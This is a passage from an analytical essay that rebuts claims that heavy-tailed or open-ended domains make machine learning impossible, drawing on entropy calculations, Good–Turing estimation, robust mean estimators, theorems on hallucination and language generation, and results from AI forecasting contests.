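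So α has to be the tail index, the exponent in P(X > x) = x^(−α). The density is then αx^(−α−1), which at α = 1 is 1/x² and integrates to 1. On this reading, Schlereth is right that the mean is infinite. At α = 1, the average is typically about 11 for 10,000 draws and about 16 for a million. About one in ten samples of 10,000 draws contains a value above 100,000, which alone adds more than 10 to the average.

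### Entropy when the mean is infinite

An infinite mean doesn't imply infinite entropy. Entropy averages the logarithm of 1/p, and logarithms grow so slowly that even enormous values of X contribute little. For a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1, the quantity to average is

ln(1/density) = (α + 1) ln X − ln α.

The average of ln X is 1/α, so the entropy is

(α + 1)/α − ln α = 1 + 1/α − ln α.

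The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. At α = 1 the entropy is exactly 2 nats.

| Tail index α | Mean | Median | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.81 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.59 | 1.26 |
| 1 | infinite | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | infinite | 4 | 3.69 |
| 0.1 | infinite | 1,024 | 13.3 |

The entropy rises as the tail gets heavier, but nothing special happens to it at α = 1.

There is a complication, because the entropy of a continuous quantity is not quite the same thing as the entropy of a list of outcomes. Mishura and Ralchenko (2025), in *Differential Shannon and Rényi entropies revisited*, point out that the continuous version can be zero or negative even when the quantity is uncertain. It is safer to check the result with whole numbers. Rounding each draw at α = 1 down to a whole number N gives

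P(N = n) = 1/(n(n + 1)),

so the chances are 1/2 for 1, 1/6 for 2, 1/12 for 3 and so on. The mean is still infinite, but the entropy is about 2.95 bits, slightly less than that of a fair eight-sided die.

A simple code shows why it is so low. Write n in binary, and put a zero in front for every digit after the first, so that a reader can tell where the number ends. The number 1 becomes 1, 2 becomes 010, and 5 becomes 00101. The code uses one bit for the number 1 and two more each time n reaches another power of two. N reaches 2^k with probability 1/2^k, so the average length is

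1 + 2 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 3 bits.

Entropy can't exceed the average length of such a code. This code uses an average of three bits per number for numbers with an infinite mean, although Schlereth claims that no compression is possible in these domains. The same calculation gives averages of 5.8 bits at α = 0.5 and 29 bits at α = 0.1.

Baccetti and Visser (2012) prove more generally, in *Infinite Shannon entropy*, that a distribution over the whole numbers has finite entropy if the average of n^ε is finite for some ε above zero. Every distribution with a power-law tail meets this condition, since one can choose an ε smaller than α.

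Infinite entropy does exist, but it takes a much heavier tail. The standard example, which Baccetti and Visser and also Mishura and Ralchenko use, is

p_n proportional to 1/(n ln² n), for n = 2, 3, 4 and so on.

Under this law, the chance of a number above a billion is about 2%, compared with one in a billion at α = 1. About one draw in 500 exceeds 10^100. The entropy is infinite because it includes a sum of terms proportional to 1/(n ln n), and that sum grows without limit. It grows so slowly, though, that the first 10^100 outcomes contribute only about 6 bits. No power law describes this tail, because the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than x^(−α) for every positive α.

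Baccetti and Visser also note that infinite entropy requires infinitely many possible outcomes, since N outcomes can have an entropy of at most log₂ N bits. A transformer that chooses from 100,000 tokens therefore has at most about 16.6 bits of entropy for the next token. An answer of at most 1,000 tokens has less than 17,000 bits, whatever the question. Any infinite entropy would therefore have to be in the world rather than in the model's output.

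Schlereth also says that the training loss diverges, which is a stronger objection. Language models train by reducing cross-entropy, the average of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the model assigned to what actually came next. Suppose the data are values of a number N that equals n with probability 1/(n(n + 1)), so its mean is infinite. A model that assigns n the probability 2^(−n), as if n were the number of coin tosses until the first head, loses n bits whenever n occurs, so its average loss is also infinite. But a model that assigns n its true probability loses only 2.95 bits on average. The first model's loss is infinite because it assumes a light tail where the tail is heavy. If it isn't known which tail is right, a program can mix the two models equally, and its total loss will be at most one bit more than that of the better model.

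### Whether information can raise uncertainty

Schlereth's "Information Opens, Entropy Rises" correctly observes that a single piece of information can make someone less certain, but it draws a false generalisation from this. Suppose a factory has a 99% chance of a routine day and a 1% chance of a crisis, which could have any of 1,024 equally likely causes. Before the day begins, the entropy is only about 0.18 bits, because a routine day is almost certain. If an alarm then signals a crisis, the entropy rises to 10 bits.

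If the alarm stays silent, however, it falls to zero, and this happens on 99 days out of 100. The average after listening for the alarm is therefore

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.10 bits,

which is less than 0.18. Shannon's theory guarantees this for any two variables X and Y:

H(X | Y) ≤ H(X).

The left side is the entropy of X that remains after learning Y, averaged over the possible values of Y. The inequality holds for heavy-tailed distributions as well as light-tailed ones. An observer therefore cannot consistently expect, before learning Y, that learning it will on average leave them less certain about X.

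The alarm also shows that entropy is a poor measure of how well someone can act. The manager who hears it becomes less certain about what is happening in the factory, but can now evacuate the building. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a person who maximises expected value never does worse on average by looking at free information before deciding. His proof assumes that the expected values exist and that the person's model covers the possibilities.

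Even the law with infinite entropy doesn't behave as Schlereth describes. Suppose someone draws a number from it and reveals only how many digits the number has. With one digit there are at most eight possibilities, and with ten digits there are nine billion, or about 33 bits. The uncertainty was infinite before, and it is now finite in every case. (Its average over all cases is still infinite, because very long numbers are common enough.)

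Schlereth would not accept the factory as a fair example. When a critic on Hacker News objected that entropy has nothing to do with new conceptual frames, Schlereth replied that his argument concerns unstable sets of symbols, where a new fact adds possible outcomes. The inequality compares the entropy of the same X before and after learning the fact, so it doesn't apply if X has changed.

That is correct, but it undermines the rest of Schlereth's argument. A tail index describes a probability distribution, which needs a fixed set of outcomes. The inequality holds for any such set, so information cannot raise entropy on average. If the set changes, Schlereth would first have to define a distribution over it before α ≤ 1 could mean anything.

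Longer lists also raise entropy when tails are light. If a lost key is equally likely to be in any of eight rooms, the entropy of its location is 3 bits. Distinguishing the left and right halves of each room raises the entropy to 4 bits, though nobody knows less about where the key is. Mishura and Ralchenko prove that if one divides the range of a continuous quantity into ever finer intervals, the entropy of the interval that contains it grows to infinity. For N equal intervals on a bounded range with every point equally likely, the entropy is log N. They show that for the normal distribution, whose tails are very light, it grows at the same logarithmic rate as the intervals shrink. The entropy of human height would therefore also diverge if one measured height in smaller and smaller fractions of a millimetre, yet people have no trouble learning about height.

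Schlereth's reply raises the real problem of how a learner should set aside probability for outcomes it has never seen or imagined. But that problem arises with any tail, heavy or light, and needs different mathematics.

### What a sample can teach

A learner that wants the mean will fail at α = 1, but most other things about the distribution are easy to learn. The median is 2, because P(X > 2) = 1/2. With n draws, the typical error of the sample median is

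1 / (2 × density at the median × √n).

The density at the median, 2, is 1/4, so the median of 10,000 draws has an error of about 0.02. Extreme values don't matter here because a draw of a billion and a draw of 3 both count the same, as above the median.

Taking logarithms removes the problem for this distribution. If X has tail index α, then P(ln X > y) = e^(−αy), so ln X has a light tail and a mean of 1/α. At α = 1, the average logarithm of 10,000 draws will typically be within 0.01 of 1. A learner who knows that the data follow a Pareto distribution from the minimum upwards can therefore estimate α to about 1%.

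Some guarantees hold for any distribution. With 10,000 independent draws, we can be 95% confident that the observed share of values above x is within 0.014 of the true probability for every x at once. This follows from an inequality that Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz published in 1956, using the best possible constant, which Pascal Massart found in 1990. So the whole curve of observed shares converges to the true one as the number of draws grows, even if the distribution has no mean.

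Learning to make good predictions or decisions works the same way, provided that the loss is bounded. Suppose that each answer costs between 0 and 1, as it does when a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs nothing. For one hypothesis, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its average loss on n examples differs from its true average loss by t or more:

P(error ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

With a million hypotheses, the chance that any of them is off by t is at most a million times as large. Setting this to 5% and solving for t gives

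t = √(ln(2 × 1,000,000 / 0.05) / (2n)).

With n = 10,000, the result is about 0.03. If a program tests all million hypotheses on the same 10,000 examples, then with 95% confidence every observed loss is within 0.03 of the true loss. The hypothesis with the lowest observed loss is then at most 0.06 worse than the best of the million. For a trillion hypotheses, the 0.03 rises only to 0.04. The calculation does not use the tail index, so the guarantee holds at α = 1, at α = 0.1, and even for the law with infinite entropy.

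The calculation guarantees learning only if the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the future cases, and one of the hypotheses is good. It also can't explain why large neural networks learn, because a network with trillions of bits of weights represents so many hypotheses that the bound would require quadrillions of examples. But Schlereth claims that heavy tails make learning impossible in principle, which is false for bounded losses.

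His claim about hallucinations mostly concerns this bounded kind of loss, if we count how often a model is wrong. In *Hallucinations are statistically negligible*, Suzuki argues that although earlier proofs show every language model must hallucinate on infinitely many inputs in the worst case, such hallucinations can be statistically negligible. Heavy tails don't prevent this. If inputs are numbers with a tail index of 1 and a system is wrong about every number above a million, it still fails only about once in a million draws. Whether actual models err that rarely is an empirical question.

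### Averages that exist but are hard to find

When α is between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. A single extreme value can still ruin the ordinary average of a sample, so statisticians have developed estimators that resist extremes. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) surveys several, including the trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values before averaging. It focuses mainly on the median of means, which *ℓ1-regression with Heavy-tailed Distributions* (2018) describes as dividing the data into groups, averaging each group, and taking the median of those averages.

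The nine values 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 1 and 900 have an ordinary average of about 101. If they are split in order into groups of three, the group averages are about 1.3, 2 and 301. The median of these is only 2, because the 900 affects just one group's average.

When the variance σ² is finite, the guarantee takes only a few steps to prove:

1. Split n values into k groups. By Chebyshev's inequality, each group average has at most a one-in-four chance of being off by more than 2σ√(k/n).
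2. The median of the averages can be off by more than that only if at least half of the groups are.
3. The groups are independent, so by Hoeffding's inequality the chance of this is at most e^(−k/8).

With 10,000 values in about 111 groups, the error is below 0.22σ except with a probability of about one in a million. At the same level of confidence, Chebyshev's inequality only bounds the error of the ordinary average by 10σ, and for some distributions the error can be almost that large.

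The same idea can be used to select prediction rules as well as estimate single numbers. In "median-of-means tournaments", candidate rules compete on groups of data. *ℓ1-regression with Heavy-tailed Distributions* credits this method to Lugosi and Mendelson, and it is the subject of *Risk minimization by median-of-means tournaments* (2016). For regression, the tournaments achieve the best possible trade-off between accuracy and confidence under minimal assumptions. The ℓ1-regression paper also compares median-of-means methods favourably with methods that cut off large values, because the latter need advance knowledge of the distribution.

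Robust estimators also help a system that learns by acting. In the bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts and must divide a limited number of plays between testing the machines and playing the one that looks best. Sébastien Bubeck, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi showed in 2013 that a program using such estimators can do about as well with heavy-tailed payouts as with light-tailed ones, as long as the variance is finite. They also proved that the best achievable performance gets worse when the variance is infinite.

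When only moments of order below α are finite, the error of the best general estimators of the mean shrinks roughly like n^(−(α−1)/α). Cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as much data when the variance is finite, about 1,000 times as much at α = 1.5, and about 100 billion times as much at α = 1.1. The mean is still finite at 1.1, so estimating it is possible in principle, but nobody will ever collect that much data. At α ≤ 1 the mean does not exist, so the median of means can't recover it. Estimation therefore gets gradually harder as α falls toward Schlereth's threshold, and the practical problems start well above it.

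### What remains of the claim

His claim survives for a learner that has to minimise an expected loss with no upper limit. If two policies both have an infinite expected loss, comparing their expected losses can't show which is better, even if one of them does well nearly all the time. But this is not really a failure of learning, because it can occur when there is nothing left to learn. In the St Petersburg game, which mathematicians have discussed since the eighteenth century, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins 2^k dollars if this takes k tosses. Every chance is known exactly. The expected prize is

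(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite, and yet few people would pay even $50 to play. They need some other basis for deciding, such as the median prize or what the casino could actually pay. If it can pay at most 2^20 dollars, about a million, the expected prize is only $21. A program can apply the same rules, though someone has to decide which rule is appropriate.

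Most real quantities have a limit of this kind. A company's value, for example, can't exceed the world's total wealth. The limit makes the true mean finite, but the mean can still be hard to estimate. With α = 1 and a largest value of a trillion times the minimum, the mean is about 28, while the average of 10,000 draws is typically about 11. The difference comes from large values so rare that the sample probably contains none of them.

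Rare catastrophes cause the same difficulty even when the loss is bounded. An error of 0.03 amounts to $3 if the worst possible loss is $100, but $30 million if it is $1 billion. The data may also contain no warning. A dam with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each year has about a 90% chance of surviving a century. Someone who knows only that it has stood for 100 years can't rule out an annual risk of nearly 3%. This gives some support to Schlereth's caution about autonomous systems where mistakes are irreversible, although the argument doesn't depend on heavy tails or on the decision-maker being a machine.

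People often estimate such risks by studying how a failure would happen instead of waiting for one. If a flood can occur only when two valves fail on the same day, and each fails independently once in a thousand days, the flood should occur about once in a million days. An engineer or a program can calculate this without ever having seen a flood, but the estimate will be far too low if a single power cut can disable both valves.

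Estimates of the tail are unreliable too. The estimate of α with an error of 1% used all 10,000 values, which is legitimate only if the whole distribution is Pareto. Usually only the largest values follow a power law. Using only the top 1% leaves 100 values and raises the error to about 10%. An estimate of 1 then means that α is probably between 0.8 and 1.2, so the data don't show whether the mean is finite. Within that range, the chance that another value from the top 1% is more than 1,000 times as large as the smallest of those 100 varies from about 1 in 250 if α is 0.8 to 1 in 4,000 if α is 1.2.

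No amount of data can settle the matter without further assumptions. If we alter any distribution with a finite mean so that one draw in a billion gives a trillion, the mean rises by about 1,000, but a sample of 10,000 draws has a 99.999% chance of not including the change. With a larger sample, a rarer and more extreme alteration could shift the mean just as much and would still probably be missed.

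This is a problem for Schlereth's own premise that social life, innovation and entrepreneurship fall in the range α ≤ 1, where the mean is infinite. A few extreme successes are not enough to establish it. Even the Pareto distribution in which 20% of people own 80% of the wealth has a tail index of about 1.16 and a finite mean. Neither an investor who has watched a hundred new companies fail nor a program with the same records can tell whether the average return on such companies is finite.

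## Inference when the possibilities are not known in advance

A heavy tail makes some values rare, but a learner can still list the possible values in advance. Schlereth's "open worlds" also include a harder case, in which the learner's list leaves out the right answer.

### Theories that nobody had listed

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise probabilities in light of new evidence. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose an astronomer in the 1870s wants to explain the drift in Mercury's orbit. She assigns a probability of 70% to an unknown planet near the Sun and 30% to a belt of small bodies. She then does a search that would have a 90% chance of revealing the planet if it existed, and sees nothing. The planet's share falls to 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, while the belt's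 stays at 0.30. After rescaling, the planet has a probability of 19% and the belt 81%.

When one wrong theory failed, she became more confident in another wrong one. General relativity, which does explain the drift, wasn't on her list, so its probability started at zero. Updating multiplies that starting probability, so no evidence can raise it.

She could add a hypothesis called "something else" and give it 20%. But to update that 20% with Bayes' rule, she needs the probability of the evidence, such as a drift of 43 arcseconds per century, if "something else" is true. That probability would be an average over theories that nobody has stated, so she can't calculate it.

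The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory because it beat every rival they could think of. Later generations then accepted a rival that nobody had thought of, even though the evidence available at the time supported it about as well. Stanford calls these rivals unconceived alternatives. Darwin, for example, thought that the parts of a parent's body send particles to the reproductive cells. According to Stanford, he never considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both grow from the same inherited material.

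Stanford's evidence concerns people, so it doesn't show that algorithms are worse than people at finding new theories. People did eventually think of the missing theories, and Bayes' rule alone would never have produced them. But a program can also search for new hypotheses, so it needs a sensible way to reserve probability for those it hasn't yet generated.

### Estimating what is missing

Sometimes a learner can measure how much it hasn't seen. The missing mass is the total probability of everything that has not yet appeared in the data. In 1953 I. J. Good published an estimate of it that he credited to Alan Turing:

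missing mass ≈ (number of items seen exactly once) / (number of draws).

This works because an extra draw, the last of n + 1, is new exactly when its value occurs only once among them, and each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to come last. The chance that the extra draw is new therefore equals the expected share of the n + 1 draws whose value occurs only once.

The distribution that gives each positive integer n a probability of 1/(n(n + 1)) has an infinite mean. A sample of 10,000 draws from it will contain about 177 different numbers, of which about 89 appear once. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is therefore 89/10,000, or about 0.9%, which matches the expected true value. Four times as many draws would halve it. So even with infinitely many possible outcomes and an infinite mean, a learner can know that the outcomes it has already seen account for more than 99% of the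 probability on the next draw.

The estimate gives an amount but doesn't describe what is unseen. In the 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet reported on butterflies he had trapped in Malaya, including 118 species of which he had only one specimen each. A formula that Good and G. H. Toulmin published in 1956 takes the number of species seen once, subtracts the number seen twice, adds the number seen three times, and so on. For Corbet's counts it predicts about 75 new species from a second period of trapping as long as the first. The counts don't show what those butterflies look like, and the formula becomes highly unstable for much longer periods.

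Good–Turing also assumes in advance that the draws come independently from one unchanging distribution and that the learner can tell whether two items are the same. Butterflies caught in a trap come close to meeting these conditions, but scientific theories don't, because each new theory depends on the ones before it.

### Making room for new possibilities

A Bayesian model can also build in a chance of novelty from the start. The Chinese restaurant process takes its name from an imaginary restaurant with unlimited tables. Each customer either joins an occupied table, with a probability proportional to the number of people there, or starts a new one. The tables stand for categories. After n customers, the chance of a new table is

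θ/(n + θ),

where θ is a number the modeller chooses. With θ = 10 and n = 990, the chance is 10/1,000, or 1%, and the restaurant will have about 47 occupied tables.

The process allows any number of categories but fixes how fast they appear. If the data follow the law 1/(n(n + 1)), a model with θ = 10 expects something new only 0.1% of the time after 10,000 draws, whereas the true figure is about 0.9%. Jim Pitman and Marc Yor studied a version with a second parameter, d, which raises the chance of a new table when there are already many:

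(θ + dK)/(n + θ),

where K is the number of occupied tables. With d = 1/2 and K = 177, this gives about 1.0%, close to the truth. A program can estimate θ and d from data. But the categories still divide up a space that someone chose beforehand. A model that sorts animals by weight and length may find a new cluster, yet it can't find out that diet matters.

Open-universe probability models, which Brian Milch, Stuart Russell and colleagues developed in 2005, allow the number of objects to be unknown. Suppose a radar operator thinks one aircraft and two aircraft are equally likely, and each aircraft has a 90% chance of appearing on a sweep. The screen shows one blip. The probability of this is 0.9 with one aircraft and 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 with two, so the chance that there is only one rises to 83%. A second sweep with one blip raises it to 96%. A full model can include false alarms and needs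 no upper limit on the number of aircraft, but its makers must specify the types of object in advance. If they leave out birds, the model will classify a flock of geese as aircraft or false alarms.

In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule, reverse Bayesianism, for how people should revise their probabilities when they become aware of a possibility they had never considered. The rule keeps the ratios between the old probabilities the same, but does not determine the probability of the new possibility. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a 60% chance of having flu and a 40% chance of having a cold, then learns of a new virus and gives it 10%. Under the rule, she should lower flu to 54% and a cold to 36%, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 2.

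Keeping the ratios can also be wrong. Suppose a detective suspects the butler and the gardener equally, and then it occurs to her that the house might have a hidden passage from the garden. She now has good reason to suspect the gardener more, although she has learned no new fact.

Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed open-minded Bayesianism in 2016. It adds a catch-all hypothesis, which covers theories nobody has thought of yet and gives the evidence no definite probability. When a scientist thinks of a new theory, it gets part of the catch-all's probability, and the scientist works out how well it would have predicted the evidence already collected. This lets the drift in Mercury's orbit count in favour of general relativity, even though astronomers had known about the drift for more than fifty years before the theory appeared. In another version, the scientist omits the catch-all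 and treats every probability as conditional on the right theory being among those listed. In both versions, the set of possible observations stays fixed, and the new theory comes from outside the calculation.

These methods specify what to do with a new hypothesis or how often to expect one, but they don't generate hypotheses. A human or a program must do that by searching through possible theories, and the obstacle is the time the search takes.

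### What the theorems about hallucination prove

A language model has the same problem whenever someone asks about a fact that was not in its training data. Schlereth's trilemma implies that false answers are unavoidable in heavy-tailed domains. Other researchers have reached similar conclusions through different arguments and with clearer proofs.

In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli use diagonalisation, much as Putnam did against predictors. They take any list of models that a program can produce, including every stage of each model's training, and define the "right" answer to question k so that it differs from the answers of models 1 to k. Every model on the list then hallucinates on infinitely many questions, even though the right answers are computable.

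But infinitely many errors can still be rare, since the billionth model could answer every question before the billionth correctly. The right answers in the proof are also defined solely to differ from the models' answers, while the capital of France does not depend on any model's answer.

Suzuki and colleagues rely on this difference between number and probability in their reply, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025). Their guarantee requires a suitable algorithm and enough good training data, but it holds whatever the correct answers are and however the inputs are distributed. They attribute any practical problem with hallucinations to the data or the algorithm, including the computing time it needs, rather than to an "innate" inevitability.

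Theirs is an existence result, which they say holds whether or not anyone could realistically prepare such data. It answers Xu and colleagues' theorem on its own terms, but it doesn't predict how often a real model will be wrong.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) does give a rate, and the Good–Turing estimate supplies it. They distinguish arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, from systematic ones, such as which of two numbers is larger. Rules can settle a systematic fact that the model has never seen. For arbitrary facts, the argument goes like this:

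1. Suppose that 20% of the training documents each contain a fact that appears nowhere else. By Good–Turing, facts missing from the training data then make up about 20% of the true distribution.
2. Suppose the model is calibrated. If one groups together all the statements to which it gives the same probability, that probability matches the true average for the group. The model must then put about 20% of its probability on statements it has never seen.
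3. Among unseen statements, false ones vastly outnumber true ones, and nothing distinguishes them. A stranger has one birthday and 364 other dates that sound just as good. Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to falsehoods.

The errors are in facts the model never saw, and the facts it saw once are used only to estimate how many unseen facts there are. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) restates the exact bound: the hallucination rate is at least the share of facts seen once, minus the calibration error and two terms that allow for chance. With a million documents, 95% confidence and perfect calibration, the minimum hallucination rate in this example is about 19.5%.

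This lower bound applies to calibrated models that produce statements without a prompt. Under these assumptions, a model that only repeats its training documents produces no false statements, but its calibration error is at least about 20%. The bound also falls as the training data grow, because the missing mass of any fixed distribution over a list of facts shrinks towards zero, though more slowly if the distribution has a heavy tail.

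Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues returned to the subject in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which considers models that can also say "I don't know". They point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. They argue that language models rarely decline to answer partly because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a wild guess has a higher expected score than declining.

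One proposal is to state a confidence level t with each question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 75%, a correct answer earns one point, a mistake loses three, and declining scores zero. If a model's confidence in its answer is 60%, its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so it should decline. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2, so it should answer. A model can follow this rule only if it can estimate roughly how likely it is to be right. Declining also gives up the chance of a correct guess, which matters a great deal when the guess would be a scientific discovery.

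### How discoveries depend on facts seen once

A discovery is a true statement that is missing from the data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model has almost no chance of making one, because every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and nearly all of them are false. Uzunoglu and colleagues instead assume that the data make some unseen statements plausible without settling whether they are true, and they call these statements the frontier.

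Let each statement on the frontier have a probability between a and b of being true. The ratio of discoveries to hallucinations that a model can expect there then lies between a/(1 − a) and b/(1 − b). If the probabilities run from 20% to 50%, the model will make between one discovery for every four hallucinations and one for every one. Uzunoglu and colleagues also prove that, apart from calibration error and sampling error, the expected probability of a discovery is at most

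b × (share of facts seen once).

A lower bound is the share of facts seen once, multiplied by a and by the fraction of the model's unseen statements that fall on the frontier. If that share is 20% and half of the unseen statements fall on the frontier, the model would make a discovery between 2% and 10% of the time.

To test this, they trained two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, to propose materials. Each model received a set of chemical elements, the required properties and a description of the crystal structure with the composition removed, and had to give the exact formula. The training data came from the November 2024 version of a materials database, and the test formulas first appeared in the September 2025 version, after both models' knowledge cutoffs. They made eleven kinds of training set, varying the share of examples whose combination of elements occurred only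 once from 0% to 100%. Both models recovered more of the new formulas as this share rose. The same happened when the models had to find a single change to a 200-letter DNA sequence that would produce a given pattern of gene activity.

More reasoning time raised the number of discoveries, but the trend remained. Training three or five times on the same data removed the trend and also worsened calibration, as the theory predicts. When new test formulas came from the same version of the database as the training data, hallucinations increased along with discoveries.

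Sets with more one-off examples are also more varied, which might have explained the result. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore repeated the materials experiment with 10,000 examples of the same 5,000 combinations of elements in every set, and the trend remained. The sets still differed in how evenly the examples were spread across combinations. In the set with no one-off examples, every combination had two examples, while in the set with the most, 4,000 combinations had one and 1,000 had six.

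The result shows that a model can generalize from its training data to correct answers it has never seen. It is weaker evidence that a model can invent a theory. The bounds depend on the existence of a frontier, and the values of a and b are hard to estimate. In the experiment, a person had already chosen the elements and the properties, and every answer was a new arrangement of familiar symbols. Training on DNA alone helped little with materials, so the ability did not carry over to a new field by itself.

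### Producing new sentences without knowing the language

A learner can sometimes produce valid new examples without ever working out the rule behind them. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) study a learner that sees true examples from an unknown language, defined as any infinite set of strings. The examples can come in any order, and the learner knows only that the language is on some possibly infinite list.

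Suppose the language consists of either all the positive whole numbers or all of them except one. A teacher lists the members and eventually reaches each one, but never says what is missing. After seeing 1 to 100, the learner can't tell whether 101 is missing or hasn't been listed yet. If the learner ever settles on "all the numbers", a number not yet listed might be the missing one, but if it never settles, it fails when the language contains all the numbers. So no method can identify the language in every case. The computer scientist E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that the same is true of many simple families of languages, as *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) recounts.

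Yet the learner can easily produce valid new members by adding 1 to the largest number so far. If 57 is the missing number, the learner may wrongly answer 57 while the largest number is 56. Once the teacher lists a number above 57, every later answer is right, even though the learner still has not identified the language.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that some method of this kind exists for every countable list of languages. Simply using the first language on the list that fits the examples would not work. If that language contains the true one and more besides, no example will ever contradict it, and *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) notes that the learner then gets stuck on it. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains how their method avoids this problem. At each stage, the method picks out languages that fit all the examples, each contained in the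 one before, and takes a new string from the smallest it has considered. The true language eventually becomes one of these, and any smaller ones are subsets of it, so from then on the strings are valid.

The learner gives up some breadth to do this. In the example, it never outputs the small numbers that the teacher has skipped so far. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) describes the general conflict between producing only valid strings and covering the whole language. This conflict also explains why the theorem is compatible with Kalai and Vempala's. Their model has to match the true frequencies, including those of facts it hasn't seen, while this learner can keep to a safe part of the language and stop making mistakes.

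The learner cannot determine when it has made its last mistake, although for a finite list of languages some fixed number of distinct examples always suffices. All the examples must be true, and the list must be supplied from outside. A single countable list could contain every language that a program can recognise, but the method needs a test for whether a string belongs to each candidate. No program can list all such tests, just as none can list every computable predictor.

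### Forecasting real events

Theorems do not settle how well programs can make inferences in domains that Schlereth considers hopeless, such as politics and business. Forecasting contests give some direct evidence, because the answers don't exist yet when forecasters enter their probabilities.

The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, with a team of ten professional forecasters. When an event happens, the bots' score is

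100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

so 80% against 75% earns them about 6.5 points. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports these averages per question:

| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals were still ahead in the summer, but the difference was tiny compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935). This doesn't prove that the two teams are equally good. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots could have been several points worse. In the summer individual ranking, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. Using more bots did not help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

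AI systems have done better in other forecasting contests. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One question was whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. The entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and every question closed within about four months. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a writer who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen likens such wins to "exhibition results", but he thinks the bots are now close to human performance, largely because of how much research they can do. For one question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic on the website of Ethiopia's election board.

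The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) makes the strongest claim. Several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable on this benchmark from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. One of these systems ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since.

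Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with superforecasters who stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the result, but its objections have substance. The superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work together and update. The AI systems also saw current market prices, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment also says that Metaculus professionals lead "by a large margin", but the 2026 results no longer support that claim.

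Dominus (2026) tested whether any forecaster on ForecastBench had added information beyond the market price. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the price, and none, human or AI, was demonstrably better after allowing for the number of tests. The leading AI system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

These results count against the claim that inference by algorithm collapses in social and political life. If it did, programs would not come this close to the best human forecasters. But the contests test only part of open-world inference, because whoever writes a question also fixes the possible answers. For example, a bot asked whether an outbreak will spread doesn't have to identify the outbreak as something to consider.

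Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year before its publication, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The experts consulted thought that superforecasters were still better at these. Nobody has tested AI forecasts over decades, because the outcomes would take that long to observe.

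The clearest forecasting failures concern AI itself. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous open problems in mathematics, that year. Uzunoglu and colleagues cite OpenAI's later construction for the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of those problems. One missed 5% forecast is weak evidence, but Astral Codex Ten reports that the best people and programs have underestimated AI progress every year. Forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, and in this case there were few to count.

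## What experiments show about leaving a frame

A forecasting question comes with its possible answers, so even a perfect forecaster might be unable to change its frame. Other experiments test that ability more directly. One clean success would refute Schlereth's claim about frames, but a failure shows only that a particular model failed under particular conditions. If a model fails all 15 independent attempts, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 18%.

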